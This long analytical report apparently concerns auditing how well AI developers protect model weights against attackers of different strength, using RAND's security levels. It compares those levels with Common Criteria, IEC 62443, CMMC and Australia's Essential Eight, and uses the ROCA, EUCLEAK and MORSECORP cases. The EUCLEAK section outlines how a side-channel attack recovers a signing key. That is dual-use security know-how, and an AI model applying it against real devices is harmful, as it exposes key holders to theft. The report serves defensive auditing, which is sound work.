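Developers rarely publish what they spend on these exercises. For example, five testers working for eight weeks at $2,000 a day each would cost $400,000. The table compares that with the budget ceiling of each attacker class and shows the cost of 59 trials that each use the full budget.

| Class | Budget for one operation | The $400,000 test as a share | Cost of 59 full-scale trials |
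|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | $1,000 | 400 times the budget | $59,000 |
| OC2 | $10,000 | 40 times the budget | $590,000 |
| OC3 | $1 million | 40% | $59 million |
| OC4 | $10 million | 4% | $590 million |
| OC5 | $1 billion | 0.04% | $59 billion |

The test is more than adequate for the two lowest classes and reasonable for OC3, but it uses less than one person-year of work, while an OC4 operation takes about 100. The table also overstates how well the test compares with attacks by the top classes, because states use tools and infrastructure that aren't included in the budget for a single operation.

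Developers can partly make up for testers being weaker than real attackers by giving the testers a head start. A zero-day might take a real attacker months of work, but the developer can give testers the access it would provide. If the testers still can't get past the remaining layers, the auditor learns something about how those layers would hold up against much stronger attackers. This is why testers get employee credentials at SL3 and look for a way out of the server at SL4. The method only covers starting positions that someone thought to grant, and it doesn't measure how often attackers would reach them.

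Some attacks are hard to rehearse, however large the testing budget. Bribery and extortion both score 4 for OC3, which makes them among the most promising methods at that level, but testers can't lawfully threaten an employee's family. They can use an employee's credentials to learn what a corrupt insider could take, but that doesn't show how many employees would give in to bribes or threats.

Red teams' expertise also limits what they can test. Gekker and colleagues judge that commercial teams can imitate OC3 and some OC4 operations, but none can fully simulate OC5. Some of these researchers work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and would benefit from more demand for it, but saying that no commercial team can fully simulate OC5 is unlikely to help its sales. *AI Integrity* (2026) adds that conventional red teams usually know little about attacks on machine learning, while specialists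 in those attacks may lack the methods of state intelligence services.

Government teams could do some of the missing testing. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes that the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, physical intrusion and social engineering, which he argues commercial testing can't replicate. At that rate, 59 trials would still take almost 15 years, and the system would change many times before they were finished. The attacks would therefore be better for finding serious flaws than for establishing a failure rate.

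### The case against the SL5 list

Critics with experience of high-security work doubt that the SL5 measures would stop a top state. They argue that a file used daily by many people on many machines won't stay secret through years of effort by the world's best intelligence services. They also say the list omits standard espionage techniques. Some of the experts RAND interviewed were just as pessimistic.

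A related objection is that graded schemes tend to measure whether an organisation enforces its policies. Even a fully enforced policy can fail if it overlooks a method of attack, and nobody knows how to write one that anticipates everything a state might try.

The critics' most practical complaint is that full isolation and a trusted supply chain are so expensive and inconvenient that companies will refuse them, install something much weaker and describe it as equivalent. The benchmark's own wording leaves room for this. RAND calls for a "completely isolated network" but allows it strictly limited external connections for "production-critical uses". Such a network may be very secure, but it isn't completely isolated.

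Thiergart and colleagues are more open about the compromises in their draft. They describe their staff vetting scheme as the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, and ask whether any private scheme can be enough for SL5. They also require developers to screen outside data for hidden attacks, but acknowledge that the best available screening doesn't work against sophisticated adversaries. A developer could implement both controls exactly as written and still hire an attacker or let in data that contains a hidden attack.

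Defenders of the list can reply that an auditor can at least check its controls by inspecting a cable, a guard post or an approval record, but can't observe an OC5 operation that hasn't happened. The critics offer no better test for the top levels, and it would be odd to ignore the available evidence because it isn't proof.

Controls also increase the resources an attack requires, which can reduce the number of attacks as well as their chance of success. Even a leading cyber power can mount only a handful of OC5 operations, so if stealing a developer's weights requires one, the state must weigh the theft against its other top priorities. The developer benefits from this even if the operation would succeed.

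Some protections also depend less on guesses about the attacker. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for SL5 facilities that uses data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction, and mathematically verified rules for communication between parts of the system. An auditor can check the hardware and the proof without estimating the attacker's skill. Both still rest on assumptions, such as that nobody tampered with the device before it arrived.

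SL5 caps outgoing data at 50 gigabytes a month, so even the most skilled thief would need 20 months to copy out a one-terabyte file. RAND advises developers to assume that a tenth of the file is enough for the thief, which cuts the time to two months, and an OC5 operation can last for years. For a model of that size, the cap gives the developer time to notice a theft, but stopping it depends on the people who review each transfer.

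The critics are right that having every SL5 control doesn't show that a top state would fail to steal the weights. Nevo, who led the work on the levels, writes that no existing facility or security plan can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against an attack by such a state. Their argument is less convincing as a reason to ignore the list, because a developer that has most of the controls is a harder target than one that doesn't. An auditor can report that difference without claiming that the weights are safe. The auditor should also describe every substitute control by what it does, not by the control it replaces.

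### What the evidence supports at each level

Confirmed controls and attack exercises support different conclusions, and both become weaker as the attackers become stronger.

| Level | If the auditor confirms every control | If realistic attacks also fail | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | The company follows practices that experts agree on; many amateurs will fail | Amateurs will probably fail, with a measured rate if there are dozens of trials | Whether staff fall for a well-made fake email |
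| SL2 | The usual openings for opportunistic attackers are closed | Opportunistic professionals will probably fail | Theft by insiders, which the level leaves out |
| SL3 | The known routes are harder for both outside groups and employees | Capable teams failed from stated starting points; a handful of trials gives only a loose limit on the success rate | How employees respond to bribes and threats |
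| SL4 | Theft probably takes more than an OC3 operation | Particular layers held, even when testers started inside | Whether most OC4 operations fail, and what happens after many attempts |
| SL5 | Theft is probably expensive even for a state | A government team found no route in the time it had | Whether any top-priority operation would fail |

At SL1 and SL2, an auditor can come close to testing directly whether a developer meets the level's definition, because realistic attacks are cheap enough to repeat. SL3 is the highest level at which a developer can hire a commercial team to attack at the full strength the level describes. The developer should run separate trials simulating outside groups and employees, since stopping one is little evidence that it can stop the other.

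At SL4, the auditor has to combine partial results. One team might show that a compromised server can't send data out, another that an intruder can't enter the data centre, and a third that a stolen administrator account opens only one layer. Together, these results make a reasonable case that an OC4 operation would struggle, but they don't give a probability that it would fail. The case is also only as strong as the argument that the three teams together covered the main routes of attack.

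The definition of SL5 requires only a plausible claim. To assess that claim, an auditor can examine the design, the controls and the results of any government exercise, then check whether the developer's reasoning holds up under informed criticism. If it does, the auditor can call the claim plausible, but confirming that it is true would require evidence that nobody outside a major intelligence service can collect.

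## Certification schemes that grade resistance to attackers

Two earlier schemes, like RAND's, define security levels by the attackers they should stop: Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying products such as smart cards, and IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems. Many other schemes mainly check whether an organisation has specified controls in place. Common Criteria and IEC 62443 are applied in easier conditions than those at an AI company, and certified products have still failed.

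### Two scales in Common Criteria

Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) applies to a specific version of a product. The developer writes a "security target", which lists the threats the product should resist and the functions that resist them. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product, and a national body checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. In Germany, this body is the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI).

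Vendors usually quote an evaluation assurance level (EAL), from EAL1 to EAL7, which describes how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. ISO (2022) defines these levels as preset packages of requirements. At EAL1, the laboratory mostly tests the product's functions against their specification. At EAL4, it also studies the design and source code, and at EAL7 the developer must describe the design in formal mathematical terms. A higher EAL means stronger evidence that the product does what the developer claims, but those claims may be modest.

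A separate scale for vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, specifies the type of attacker a product must resist. The table follows Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the current manual for laboratories, and adds the lowest EAL that includes each level.

| Level | Attacker the product should resist | How the laboratory looks for weaknesses | Lowest EAL |
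|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Basic | Searches public information | EAL1 |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Basic | Also analyses the developer's documents, without a set plan | EAL2 |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-Basic | Also follows up anything that looks suspicious and searches academic research | EAL4 |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate | Analyses all the design evidence by a method fixed in advance | EAL5 |
| AVA_VAN.5 | High | Does the same for a stronger attacker | EAL6 |

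A developer can ask for a product to be evaluated at a higher AVA_VAN level than its EAL includes. Evaluators may therefore have tested two EAL4 products for resistance to attackers of different ability, and a buyer has to check each product's AVA_VAN level to find out.

A certificate also provides little evidence about attackers above its level. FMV, which runs the Swedish scheme, explains that a laboratory will typically not even recognise weaknesses that only a far stronger attacker could exploit. An evaluation at AVA_VAN.2, for example, would not consider attacks that need Moderate potential or more.

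### Scoring an attack

To decide whether the named attacker could carry out an attack that works, the laboratory adds up points for the effort the attack takes, called its attack potential. The table shows the five factors and their points in an example from the manual, in which an attacker guesses another user's PIN at an unguarded terminal.

| Factor | Points | PIN attack |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time, including finding the weakness | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for two weeks, 4 for a month, 7 for two, 10 for three, 13 for four, 15 for five, 17 for six, 19 for longer | 1 |
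| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several distinct fields | 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 if public, 3 if restricted, 7 if sensitive, 11 if critical | 0 |
| Window of opportunity (access to the product) | 0 if unlimited, 1 if easy, 4 if moderate, 10 if difficult | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 if standard, 4 if specialised, 7 if custom-made, 9 if several kinds are custom-made | 0 |

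The PIN must have at least four digits, all different, so there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possible four-digit PINs. The system forbids the 14 that run in sequence, such as 4567, which leaves 5,026. An attacker can try 60 an hour without triggering the lock and will need about 2,513 attempts on average, or 42 hours. A layman can do this within a week, with easy access and no special equipment. Common Criteria gives the attack a total of 1 point, although the points in its own table add up to 2, and the PIN fails at every level with either total.

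| Points | Attack potential needed | Highest level the product can keep if the attack works |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.5 |

One successful attack below the threshold is enough to fail a product. If a laboratory breaks a chip with a 21-point attack, the chip can't be certified at AVA_VAN.5.

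The points are approximate. Common Criteria says that the values are not mathematically proven and may need adjusting for each technology. It also warns that several weaknesses with high individual scores may be easier to exploit together, because exploiting one can make another easier to exploit.

The Common Criteria scale also stops well below the capability of a state attacker. Experts in several fields who spend five months attacking a product that anyone can buy, using specialised equipment and public information, would score 27 points (15 for time, 8 for expertise and 4 for equipment). That is already beyond High. RAND would put an operation of that length in OC3 if it involved ten people and less than $1 million. An OC3 operation could therefore defeat a product with the top Common Criteria grade without contradicting its certificate. RAND's classes grow from one person to 1,000, whereas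 Common Criteria gives a large group of proficient people the same 3 points as one.

### The four levels of IEC 62443

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Society of Automation wrote IEC 62443 for the systems that run factories, power stations and waterworks. It has four levels, plus a level 0 with no requirements.

| Level | Kind of violation | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
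|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| 2 | Deliberate, by simple means | Low | General | Low |
| 3 | Deliberate, by sophisticated means | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
| 4 | Deliberate, by sophisticated means | Extended | Specific to control systems | High |

IEC 62443 also abbreviates "security level" to SL, so a supplier's "SL3 certified" may be unrelated to RAND's SL3. The standard describes attackers less precisely than RAND does, because its definitions don't quantify "moderate" resources. Motivation is also hard to assess. Common Criteria leaves it out of its points table because it rarely helps estimate how likely an attack is.

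The owner of a plant first divides it into zones, groups of equipment with similar security needs, and the connections between them. Each zone then has three kinds of level:

- The **target level** is what the owner decides the zone needs, after assessing the risks.
- The **capability level** is what a product or system can provide if someone configures it properly, without extra measures from outside.
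- The **achieved level** is what the zone has in operation.

Each can be a list of seven values, called a vector, because IEC 62443 sorts its requirements into seven groups. The table shows an invented zone that controls a turbine.

| Group of requirements | Target | Capability | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication: who is connecting | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Use control: what each user may do | 2 | 3 | 2 |
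| System integrity: protection against tampering | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Data confidentiality | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Restricted data flow: separation between zones | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Timely response to events | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Resource availability: staying in operation | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The owner would write the target as {3, 2, 3, 1, 3, 2, 3} and the achieved level as {1, 2, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3}. A 1 is enough for data confidentiality because the turbine's readings are not secret, but it is a serious shortfall for authentication, where the target is 3. The achieved values average 2, which hides this difference.

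The example also shows why the level a system achieves can differ from the level it is capable of. For authentication, level 1 requires the system to identify its human users. Level 2 requires it to identify each one individually, and level 3 adds a second factor for logins over untrusted networks. The turbine's system can do all of this, but the operators share one password, so the zone achieves only level 1. For data flow, the zone achieves a higher level than the product is capable of, because the owner has installed a separate one-way gateway. The zone falls short on response to events because someone has switched off the monitoring.

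The achieved level is the hardest to establish because it depends on how people have installed, connected and used the equipment, and it can drop as soon as an engineer opens a port for a repair. The owner can set the target level without inspecting the equipment, and a laboratory can test a product's capability level once, under controlled conditions.

IEC 62443 also has no simple test of whether a plant would stop the named attacker. It translates its levels into detailed requirements for systems and components, and meeting these mainly shows capability. An assessor can check whether the plant applies them but, as with RAND's benchmarks, this doesn't show that the attacker would fail.

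### ROCA

Common Criteria does have such a test, since laboratories attack the products. In 2017, Czech researchers published a flaw that these tests had missed, called ROCA ("Return of Coppersmith's Attack"). It was in code that the German manufacturer Infineon supplied with its security chips to create keys for RSA, a widely used encryption method. An RSA key depends on two large prime numbers that nobody else can guess. anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017) explains that the primes from Infineon's code had a structure that made them much easier to guess than random ones. An attacker could work out some private keys from the public ones, without touching the chip.

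The ROCA flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified at EAL5 with additional requirements, according to CRoCS's *ROCA*, the page of the researchers who found it. Entrust's *Impact of ROCA on SSL* (2017) reports that the researchers told Infineon in early February 2017 and agreed to wait eight months before publishing. The flaw had therefore gone unnoticed for about five years. Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu released software updates and guidance.

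The scheme's current manual excludes weaknesses in a cryptographic algorithm from vulnerability analysis, but laboratories still have to check that the developer implemented the algorithm correctly. ROCA, which came from a poor method of choosing primes, could be classed as either an algorithm weakness or an implementation error. The distinction makes no difference to a buyer, because the attacker gets the key in both cases.

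The scheme continued to certify Infineon's chips. ROCA had given laboratories a reason to examine the company's cryptographic code closely, but they missed another flaw that was already there.

### EUCLEAK

Roche, a researcher at the French security company NinjaLab, described that flaw in *EUCLEAK* (September 2024). Roche copied the secret key from a YubiKey 5, a small device that people plug into a computer to prove who they are. The device relied on Infineon's chip and code.

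To sign a message, the chip combines its private key with a fresh secret number called a nonce. Anyone who learns one nonce can calculate the key:

d = r⁻¹ × (k × s − h) mod N

Here d is the private key, k is the nonce, r and s make up the signature, h is a digest of the message and N is a public constant. The chip also had to compute the inverse of the nonce, and the time each step took depended on the numbers involved. Roche placed an electromagnetic probe over the chip, timed the steps and reconstructed the nonce. Infineon had disguised the nonce by multiplying it by a random number, but that number was short enough for a computer to try every possible value.

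The basic equipment cost about €10,000. Roche also used a better oscilloscope, which added about €30,000, but believed the cheaper one would have been enough. The attacker needs a few minutes of measurements on an opened device and about a day of computing afterwards.

Roche estimated that the flaw had existed for 14 years. The affected chips and code passed about 80 evaluations at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5 from 2010 to 2024. More than 25 of the certificates Roche lists date from 2018 or later, after ROCA.

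If each of the 80 evaluations had independently had a 5 percent chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them missed it would have been 0.95⁸⁰, or under 2 percent. So either each evaluation had very little chance of finding it, or they tended to miss the same things. The scheme lets laboratories reuse results from earlier evaluations, which saves work but can preserve an early mistake.

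It is less clear that the certificates were wrong when BSI and other bodies issued them. The table uses the general points system to score the attack twice, once for Roche's discovery and once for a laboratory that repeats it in two weeks with the published paper. These scores are not official, because laboratories rate chips with a version of the system adapted to smart cards.

| Factor | Roche's discovery | Repeat from the paper |
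|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 19 | 2 |
| Expertise (expert) | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge (public) | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity (easy) | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment (specialised) | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 30, beyond High | 13, Enhanced-Basic |

At 30 points, the attack is beyond what AVA_VAN.5 covers. But Roche's two years included long pauses, so the result could depend on how much of that time counts as work. If the work took four months, the total is 24 and the chip fails AVA_VAN.5, but if it took five, the total is 26 and the chip passes.

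Publishing an attack removes most of the effort needed to repeat it. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security company NCC Group reproduced the EUCLEAK attack after a request in late 2024. If an attack is rated at 13 points, the chip can keep no more than AVA_VAN.2, even though the chip itself has not changed.

The certified chips described in EUCLEAK are still hard to attack, because an attacker needs the device itself, expert skills and specialised equipment. Roche advised people to keep using their YubiKeys because they protect well against fake login pages.

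### What the scheme did after EUCLEAK

Roche informed Infineon, Yubico (which makes the YubiKey) and the German and French certification bodies on 19 April 2024. Yubico was already replacing Infineon's code with its own and released the new version on 6 May. It can't update the firmware on older YubiKeys, so those with versions below 5.7 remain vulnerable. Infineon had a working patch by late July.

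BSI responded by certifying corrected products under the scheme. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports three certificates for updated trusted platform modules (TPMs), the chips that help a computer check its own software when it starts. One, BSI (2024), is dated 9 October and is valid for five years.

BSI handled some TPMs with the old firmware differently. In August 2025, 16 months after Roche's warning, BSI (2025) recertified a TPM whose hardware and software had not changed. It cited "recently acquired new knowledge" and cut the certified functions to one, the process for installing an update. It also dropped the claim that the chip met the standard set of requirements for TPMs. BSI did not name EUCLEAK, but the update is to firmware covered by one of the three certificates that heise online linked to the flaw.

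The narrower certificate still lists EAL4 with AVA_VAN.4. A buyer who reads only the levels would think the old chip still resists Moderate attackers in all its functions, although the certificate now covers only the update process. The same could happen with the RAND levels if a developer keeps its "SL3" claim but quietly applies it to fewer places or models.

In the same report, BSI also warns that it may revoke the certificate if someone finds an exploitable vulnerability. The corresponding passage in the October 2024 certificate has no such warning, though it recommends regular reassessment.

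Certification at the highest level of attack resistance also continues. In December 2025, BSI's *EUCC-3087-2025-12-0001* (2025) certified a group of Infineon chips at AVA_VAN.5 under the European Union's new version of the scheme. Roche had listed one of these chips among those affected. A buyer who wants to use one for signatures should check that the certificate covers the signature code and that Infineon has corrected that code.

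### What an AI company lacks

Common Criteria missed these flaws even though it had three advantages that an auditor of an AI company doesn't have by default.

First, a certified product stays the same. BSI's certificates identify the firmware down to the build number, and any change requires maintenance or a new certification. An AI company may change its code many times a day, hire new staff every week and open a data centre between an auditor's visits, so a certificate this strict would be out of date almost immediately. IEC 62443 has less of this problem because it covers industrial plants, which change more slowly than software and have defined boundaries, but a developer that rents computers from several cloud providers has no such clear boundary.

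Attacks on a chip are also repeatable. Roche practised on a cheap smart card with a similar chip, then bought two new YubiKeys to see how hard the case was to open. A laboratory can destroy dozens of samples and start again. But testers have no duplicate of an AI company to practise on, and a team that tries to bribe an engineer can't repeat the experiment on the same engineer.

Finally, licensed laboratories carry out Common Criteria evaluations, and certification bodies supervise them. Germany's BSI, for example, monitors every evaluation to keep procedures and ratings uniform. AI companies can choose their own testers, and no one checks that two testing firms would judge the same attack alike. A government could create a similar system for AI companies, but it would first need tests for whole organisations that different laboratories could apply in the same way.

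The score bands don't apply well to model-weight security either. They treat all attacks longer than six months the same, whereas an OC4 operation can last a year and an OC5 operation longer. They were also designed for products, which an attacker can often buy and study in private.

### What carries over

Auditors can still use the idea of scoring effort. When a red team finds a route to the weights, an auditor can record how long it took and what skills, knowledge, access and equipment it needed, then add the number of people and the cost. From this record, the auditor can tell which of RAND's attacker classes could use the route. The record also makes it harder for a developer to dismiss a successful attack as unrealistic, because the developer has to say which part of it is wrong. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has extended attack potential beyond single products in a method for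 choosing security levels across a whole sector.

The auditor should score insiders separately, because one combined score would understate the danger from them. Suppose a proficient attacker can copy the weights in a day from an unmonitored server that only one team knows about. An outsider gets 3 points for expertise, 7 for sensitive knowledge and at least 1 for access, for a total of at least 11. A researcher on that team already has the knowledge, so the same theft is easier and scores only 4.

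Common Criteria's separation of two scales also suits an audit of an AI company. The report should state both how long the auditors looked, such as two weeks, and whose attacks they looked for, such as a criminal group's.

The auditor can use IEC 62443's distinction between target, capability and achieved levels. Google DeepMind's recommendation of SL3 for models that accelerate AI research is a target. A chip that can keep weights encrypted while a model runs has a capability, which protects the weights only if the developer switches it on and nobody can get around it. The achieved level is the one that matters for a theft today, but developers' policies and suppliers' brochures mostly describe the other two. The standard's vector, which gives a separate level for each category of requirement, can also keep a weak area visible. Which categories would suit an AI company is a later question.

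Certificates are most useful for components that stay fixed, such as a one-way gateway or a tamperproof casing. Even then, an auditor has to check which version was certified and what the certificate covers. RAND's SL2 benchmark calls for hardware security keys, and in early 2024 an auditor who found YubiKeys in use could reasonably have marked that control as implemented. Now the auditor should ask for the firmware version, and for a plan to replace any key with firmware below 5.7 that protects access to the weights.

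## Certification schemes that grade controls

Many security certification schemes have an assessor compare an organisation's controls with a list and award a level if enough of them are in place, without requiring anyone to test the controls by attacking them. An auditor who only confirmed that the controls in RAND's benchmarks were in place would be doing the same. The most useful precedent is the US Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), because contractors graded themselves against its main list for years before the government checked some of the grades. RAND's SL3 benchmark also includes the measures from CMMC's highest level.

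### The three levels of CMMC

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, relies on about 200,000 companies, many of which keep sensitive government information on their own computers. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, traces CMMC to a 2019 finding by the department's inspector general that contractors did not consistently follow the security rules for such information. The department set up the programme in 2020 to check that contractors followed the rules, and simplified it in 2024.

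| Level | Information the company handles | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public details of a government contract | 15 | The company itself, every year |
| 2 | "Controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret | 110, from NIST SP 800-171 | The company itself or, if the information is defence-related, an authorised outside firm, every three years |
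| 3 | Critical information of the same kind | The same 110, plus 24 more | The department's own assessment centre, every three years |

At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies.

CMMC's levels depend on how sensitive the information is, whereas RAND's depend on who might steal it. Only CMMC Level 3 is aimed at a type of attacker, with 24 extra requirements for "advanced persistent threats", a term that usually refers to state hackers. Even there, the department doesn't say how large an operation the company should withstand. A Level 2 certificate therefore shows which list of requirements the company has met, but not which attackers it could stop.

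### The phase-in and its suspension

The department began writing CMMC into contracts on 10 November 2025 and planned to finish within three years. In the first phase, companies assess themselves at Levels 1 and 2. The second phase was due on 10 November 2026 and would have brought in outside assessments for Level 2.

The War Department (2026) suspended the second phase on 13 July, before it started, citing the cost to small businesses and a shortage of assessors. The department had earlier estimated that an assessment would cost about $4,000 to $118,000, depending on the type. In December 2025, 92 firms were authorised to carry out assessments, and GAO warned in March that the department had not planned for what to do if that was too few.

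The Department of War also told agencies to remove requirements for outside and government certification from open solicitations, and later from existing contracts, according to *DoD CMMC Phase II*, a summary by the law firm Pillsbury. It now relies on self-assessments and "select government-led assessments". A task force reviewed the whole programme. It had outlined short- and medium-term steps by late October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The department had not announced a restart of the second phase by early December 2026.

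Because of the suspension, an auditor is unlikely to find a government certificate to rely on and will have to check up to 134 requirements directly. The measures in RAND's SL3 benchmark stay the same. Some companies may still have a Level 2 certificate. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes an industry survey in which most respondents either had one or were still working towards it.

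### How the points work

At CMMC Level 2, a company starts with 110 points, one for each requirement, and loses points for each requirement it fails. The eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology* bases the deductions on the damage that a missing control could do.

| Likely effect if the requirement is missing | Number of requirements | Points lost for each | Largest total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant exploitation of the network, or theft of the information | 42 | 5 | 210 |
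| Depends on how much is in place (multi-factor login and encryption) | 2 | 3 or 5 | 10 |
| Specific and confined | 14 | 3 | 42 |
| Limited or indirect | 51 | 1 | 51 |
| No assessment is possible (a written security plan) | 1 | No score | None |

A company with only a security plan would lose 313 points and score 110 − 313 = −203, the lowest possible score.

A company can earn partial credit on only two requirements. It loses three points instead of five if it uses multi-factor login only for remote and privileged users, or if it encrypts the information with a product that the government has not validated. Assessors split every other requirement into objectives, as in NIST's procedures for SP 800-171, and deduct the full points if the company fails a single objective.

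A company can get a perfect score even if some of the 110 controls aren't working. Assessors count a requirement as met if it doesn't apply to the company, or if the company has a temporary fault and is making documented progress on a repair. They also accept a substitute, but only if the department's chief information officer has ruled it equally effective and nothing relevant has changed since.

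A company that falls short can get a conditional status, which is enough to win a contract. The rule, as copied in CustomsMobile's *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements*, sets two main conditions. The company must score at least 88 points, which is 80 percent of the maximum, and each open gap must generally be worth no more than one point. The Federal Register (2025) limits the status to 180 days, and the company must close the gaps in that time.

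The second condition often matters more than the first. A company that fails 22 one-point requirements scores 88 and can get conditional status, but one that fails only the requirement for protection against malicious software scores 105 and can't. The department evidently did not want many minor controls to make up for a missing major one. RAND gives no weights that would let an auditor make the same distinction, and scoring a partly met security level is a separate problem.

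At Level 3, each of the 24 extra requirements is worth one point. A company can't attempt them until it has scored the full 110 at Level 2.

### What happened when companies scored themselves

MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, reported a security score of 104 to the Defense Department in January 2021. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that its score was −142, but the company did not correct the official record until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. The Justice Department reports these facts in *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, its 2025 announcement that the company had settled claims that it billed the army and air force while knowing it did not meet their security requirements.

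A score of 104 means six lost points, which could be six minor gaps, while a score of −142 means 252 lost points. Failing every one-point and three-point requirement would account for only 93 of those, so MORSECORP must have failed at least 32 of the 44 requirements worth up to five points. Its systems may have changed in the 18 months between the scores, but it admitted that it had not fully implemented the requirements at any time from January 2018 to February 2023.

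The case became public because of a whistleblower, who received $851,000 of the settlement. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the settlement as the first under the US False Claims Act based on a contractor's failure to update its own score after an outside assessment produced a lower one. The Act covers claims for government money, so MORSECORP's score had a legal weight that an AI developer's blog post about its security normally would not.

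The available averages suggest that inflated self-scores were not limited to one extreme case. Etactics' *CyberAB September Town Hall*, a vendor's account of figures from the department's assessment centre in about 2022, reports an average score of 56 when companies assessed themselves and −58 when the centre assessed them. The difference is 114 points, more than a third of the scale. This gap may exaggerate how much companies inflated their scores, because the centre's reviews were aimed at smaller contractors and Etactics does not say whether the two averages cover the same companies.

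Etactics also reports that the centre noticed many contractors lowering their own scores after the department announced the reviews in March 2022. This is better evidence of inflated scores than the averages, because the companies were correcting themselves. A sudden decline in security across many contractors in the same few months is a much less likely explanation.

Higher self-scores since then are hard to interpret. In August 2026, MeriTalk reported on a vendor-commissioned survey of 302 contractors in which the average score had risen to 51, from −12 in 2024. Over the same period, as companies prepared for CMMC, the share of respondents confident that their scores were accurate fell from 89 to 65 percent. Companies may have improved their security while learning how much the assessment demands. Only 67 percent of respondents had submitted a score. The survey's average for 2022 was −25,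 about 80 points below the self-score average that Etactics reports for roughly that time, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for the whole industry.

The DoD Inspector General (2022) audited a group of contractors and found that five lacked automated controls on removable storage, four left unused accounts active and two did not encrypt their workstations' hard drives. These settings are simple to check, but the officials who managed the contracts had not verified them.

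The Department of Defense's assessment method (DoD, 2020) assigns "Low" confidence to any score that a company gives itself. An auditor should likewise treat an AI developer's self-reported security level as a claim to test. It would help to ask the developer for a self-score on each control before the audit begins. If the developer says that 40 controls are in place and the auditor can confirm only 25, the auditor has a reason to doubt the developer's other statements, including those about systems that no outsider may inspect.

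### Outside assessors also need checking

Hiring an outside firm removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but someone still has to check that the firm is competent. Under CMMC, a private accreditation body called the Cyber AB authorises each firm after the DoD's assessment centre has inspected the firm's own security. The DoD Inspector General (2025) found that the department had no process for verifying that the Cyber AB authorised only firms that met all the requirements. The department therefore couldn't rule out that unqualified firms had passed insecure contractors, though the finding doesn't show that any did.

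Nobody accredits firms to assess RAND levels, so a reader of such an audit should look for the assessors' names and experience, and for enough detail to repeat the important tests.

Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, raises a more basic objection in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, saying that "Compliance doesn't equal security" and criticising assessments that capture a single moment. Davies adds that CMMC doesn't address keeping a manufacturing line running through an attack, although the department relies on many contractors for manufacturing. The list was written to protect information, so a factory could score 110 and still be easy to shut down. RAND's levels have a similar limit because they leave out sabotage.

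Contractors' opinions don't settle whether the programme was worth its cost. More than half of the over 1,100 responses to the department's review supported the pause, but the pause would save contractors money. Assessment firms, which would lose business, asked how the department would now prove that contractors follow the rules.

### The Essential Eight

CMMC has the right kind of assessment for a comparison with RAND's benchmarks, but its levels don't name attackers. Australia's Essential Eight has both features. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, recommends eight protective strategies:

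- updating applications
- updating operating systems
- multi-factor login
- limiting administrators' privileges
- allowing only approved programs to run
- restricting macros, the small programs inside office documents
- switching off risky features in browsers and similar software
- regular backups

ASD grades each strategy from Maturity Level Zero, which means significant weaknesses, to Level Three. Since 2021 it has defined the levels by attackers' tradecraft (their tools and methods) and by how determined they are to reach a particular target. The examples in the table come from the November 2023 version.

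| Level | Attackers it is meant to address | Approved programs only | Updates for office software |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Use widely available tools against any victim they can find | On workstations | Within two weeks |
| Two | Invest more time in a target and in making their tools work | Also on servers that face the internet | Within two weeks |
| Three | Adapt to the target and depend much less on public tools | Also on all other servers | Within 48 hours if the flaw is critical |

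The Essential Eight maturity model from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) is the closest structural match to RAND's scheme. For each level, ASD first describes an attacker and then lists the controls it expects to be enough against that attacker. An assessor checks the controls, but a standard assessment does not establish that the attacker would fail. Each level includes the requirements of the level below, as in RAND's benchmarks.

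ASD advises organisations to reach the same level in all eight strategies before aiming for a higher one. An organisation at Level Three for seven strategies and Level One for multi-factor login is therefore at Level One overall. This is because attackers choose their route, and updating office software quickly doesn't stop someone who has a stolen password.

The Essential Eight covers a much narrower range of attacks than RAND's levels. ASD designed it for ordinary office networks connected to the internet, and none of its strategies deals with bribery, planted employees or burglary. ASD states that even Level Three won't stop attackers who are willing and able to invest enough time, money and effort. RAND's SL4 and SL5 are about those attackers, so reaching Level Three isn't evidence that an AI developer meets either one.

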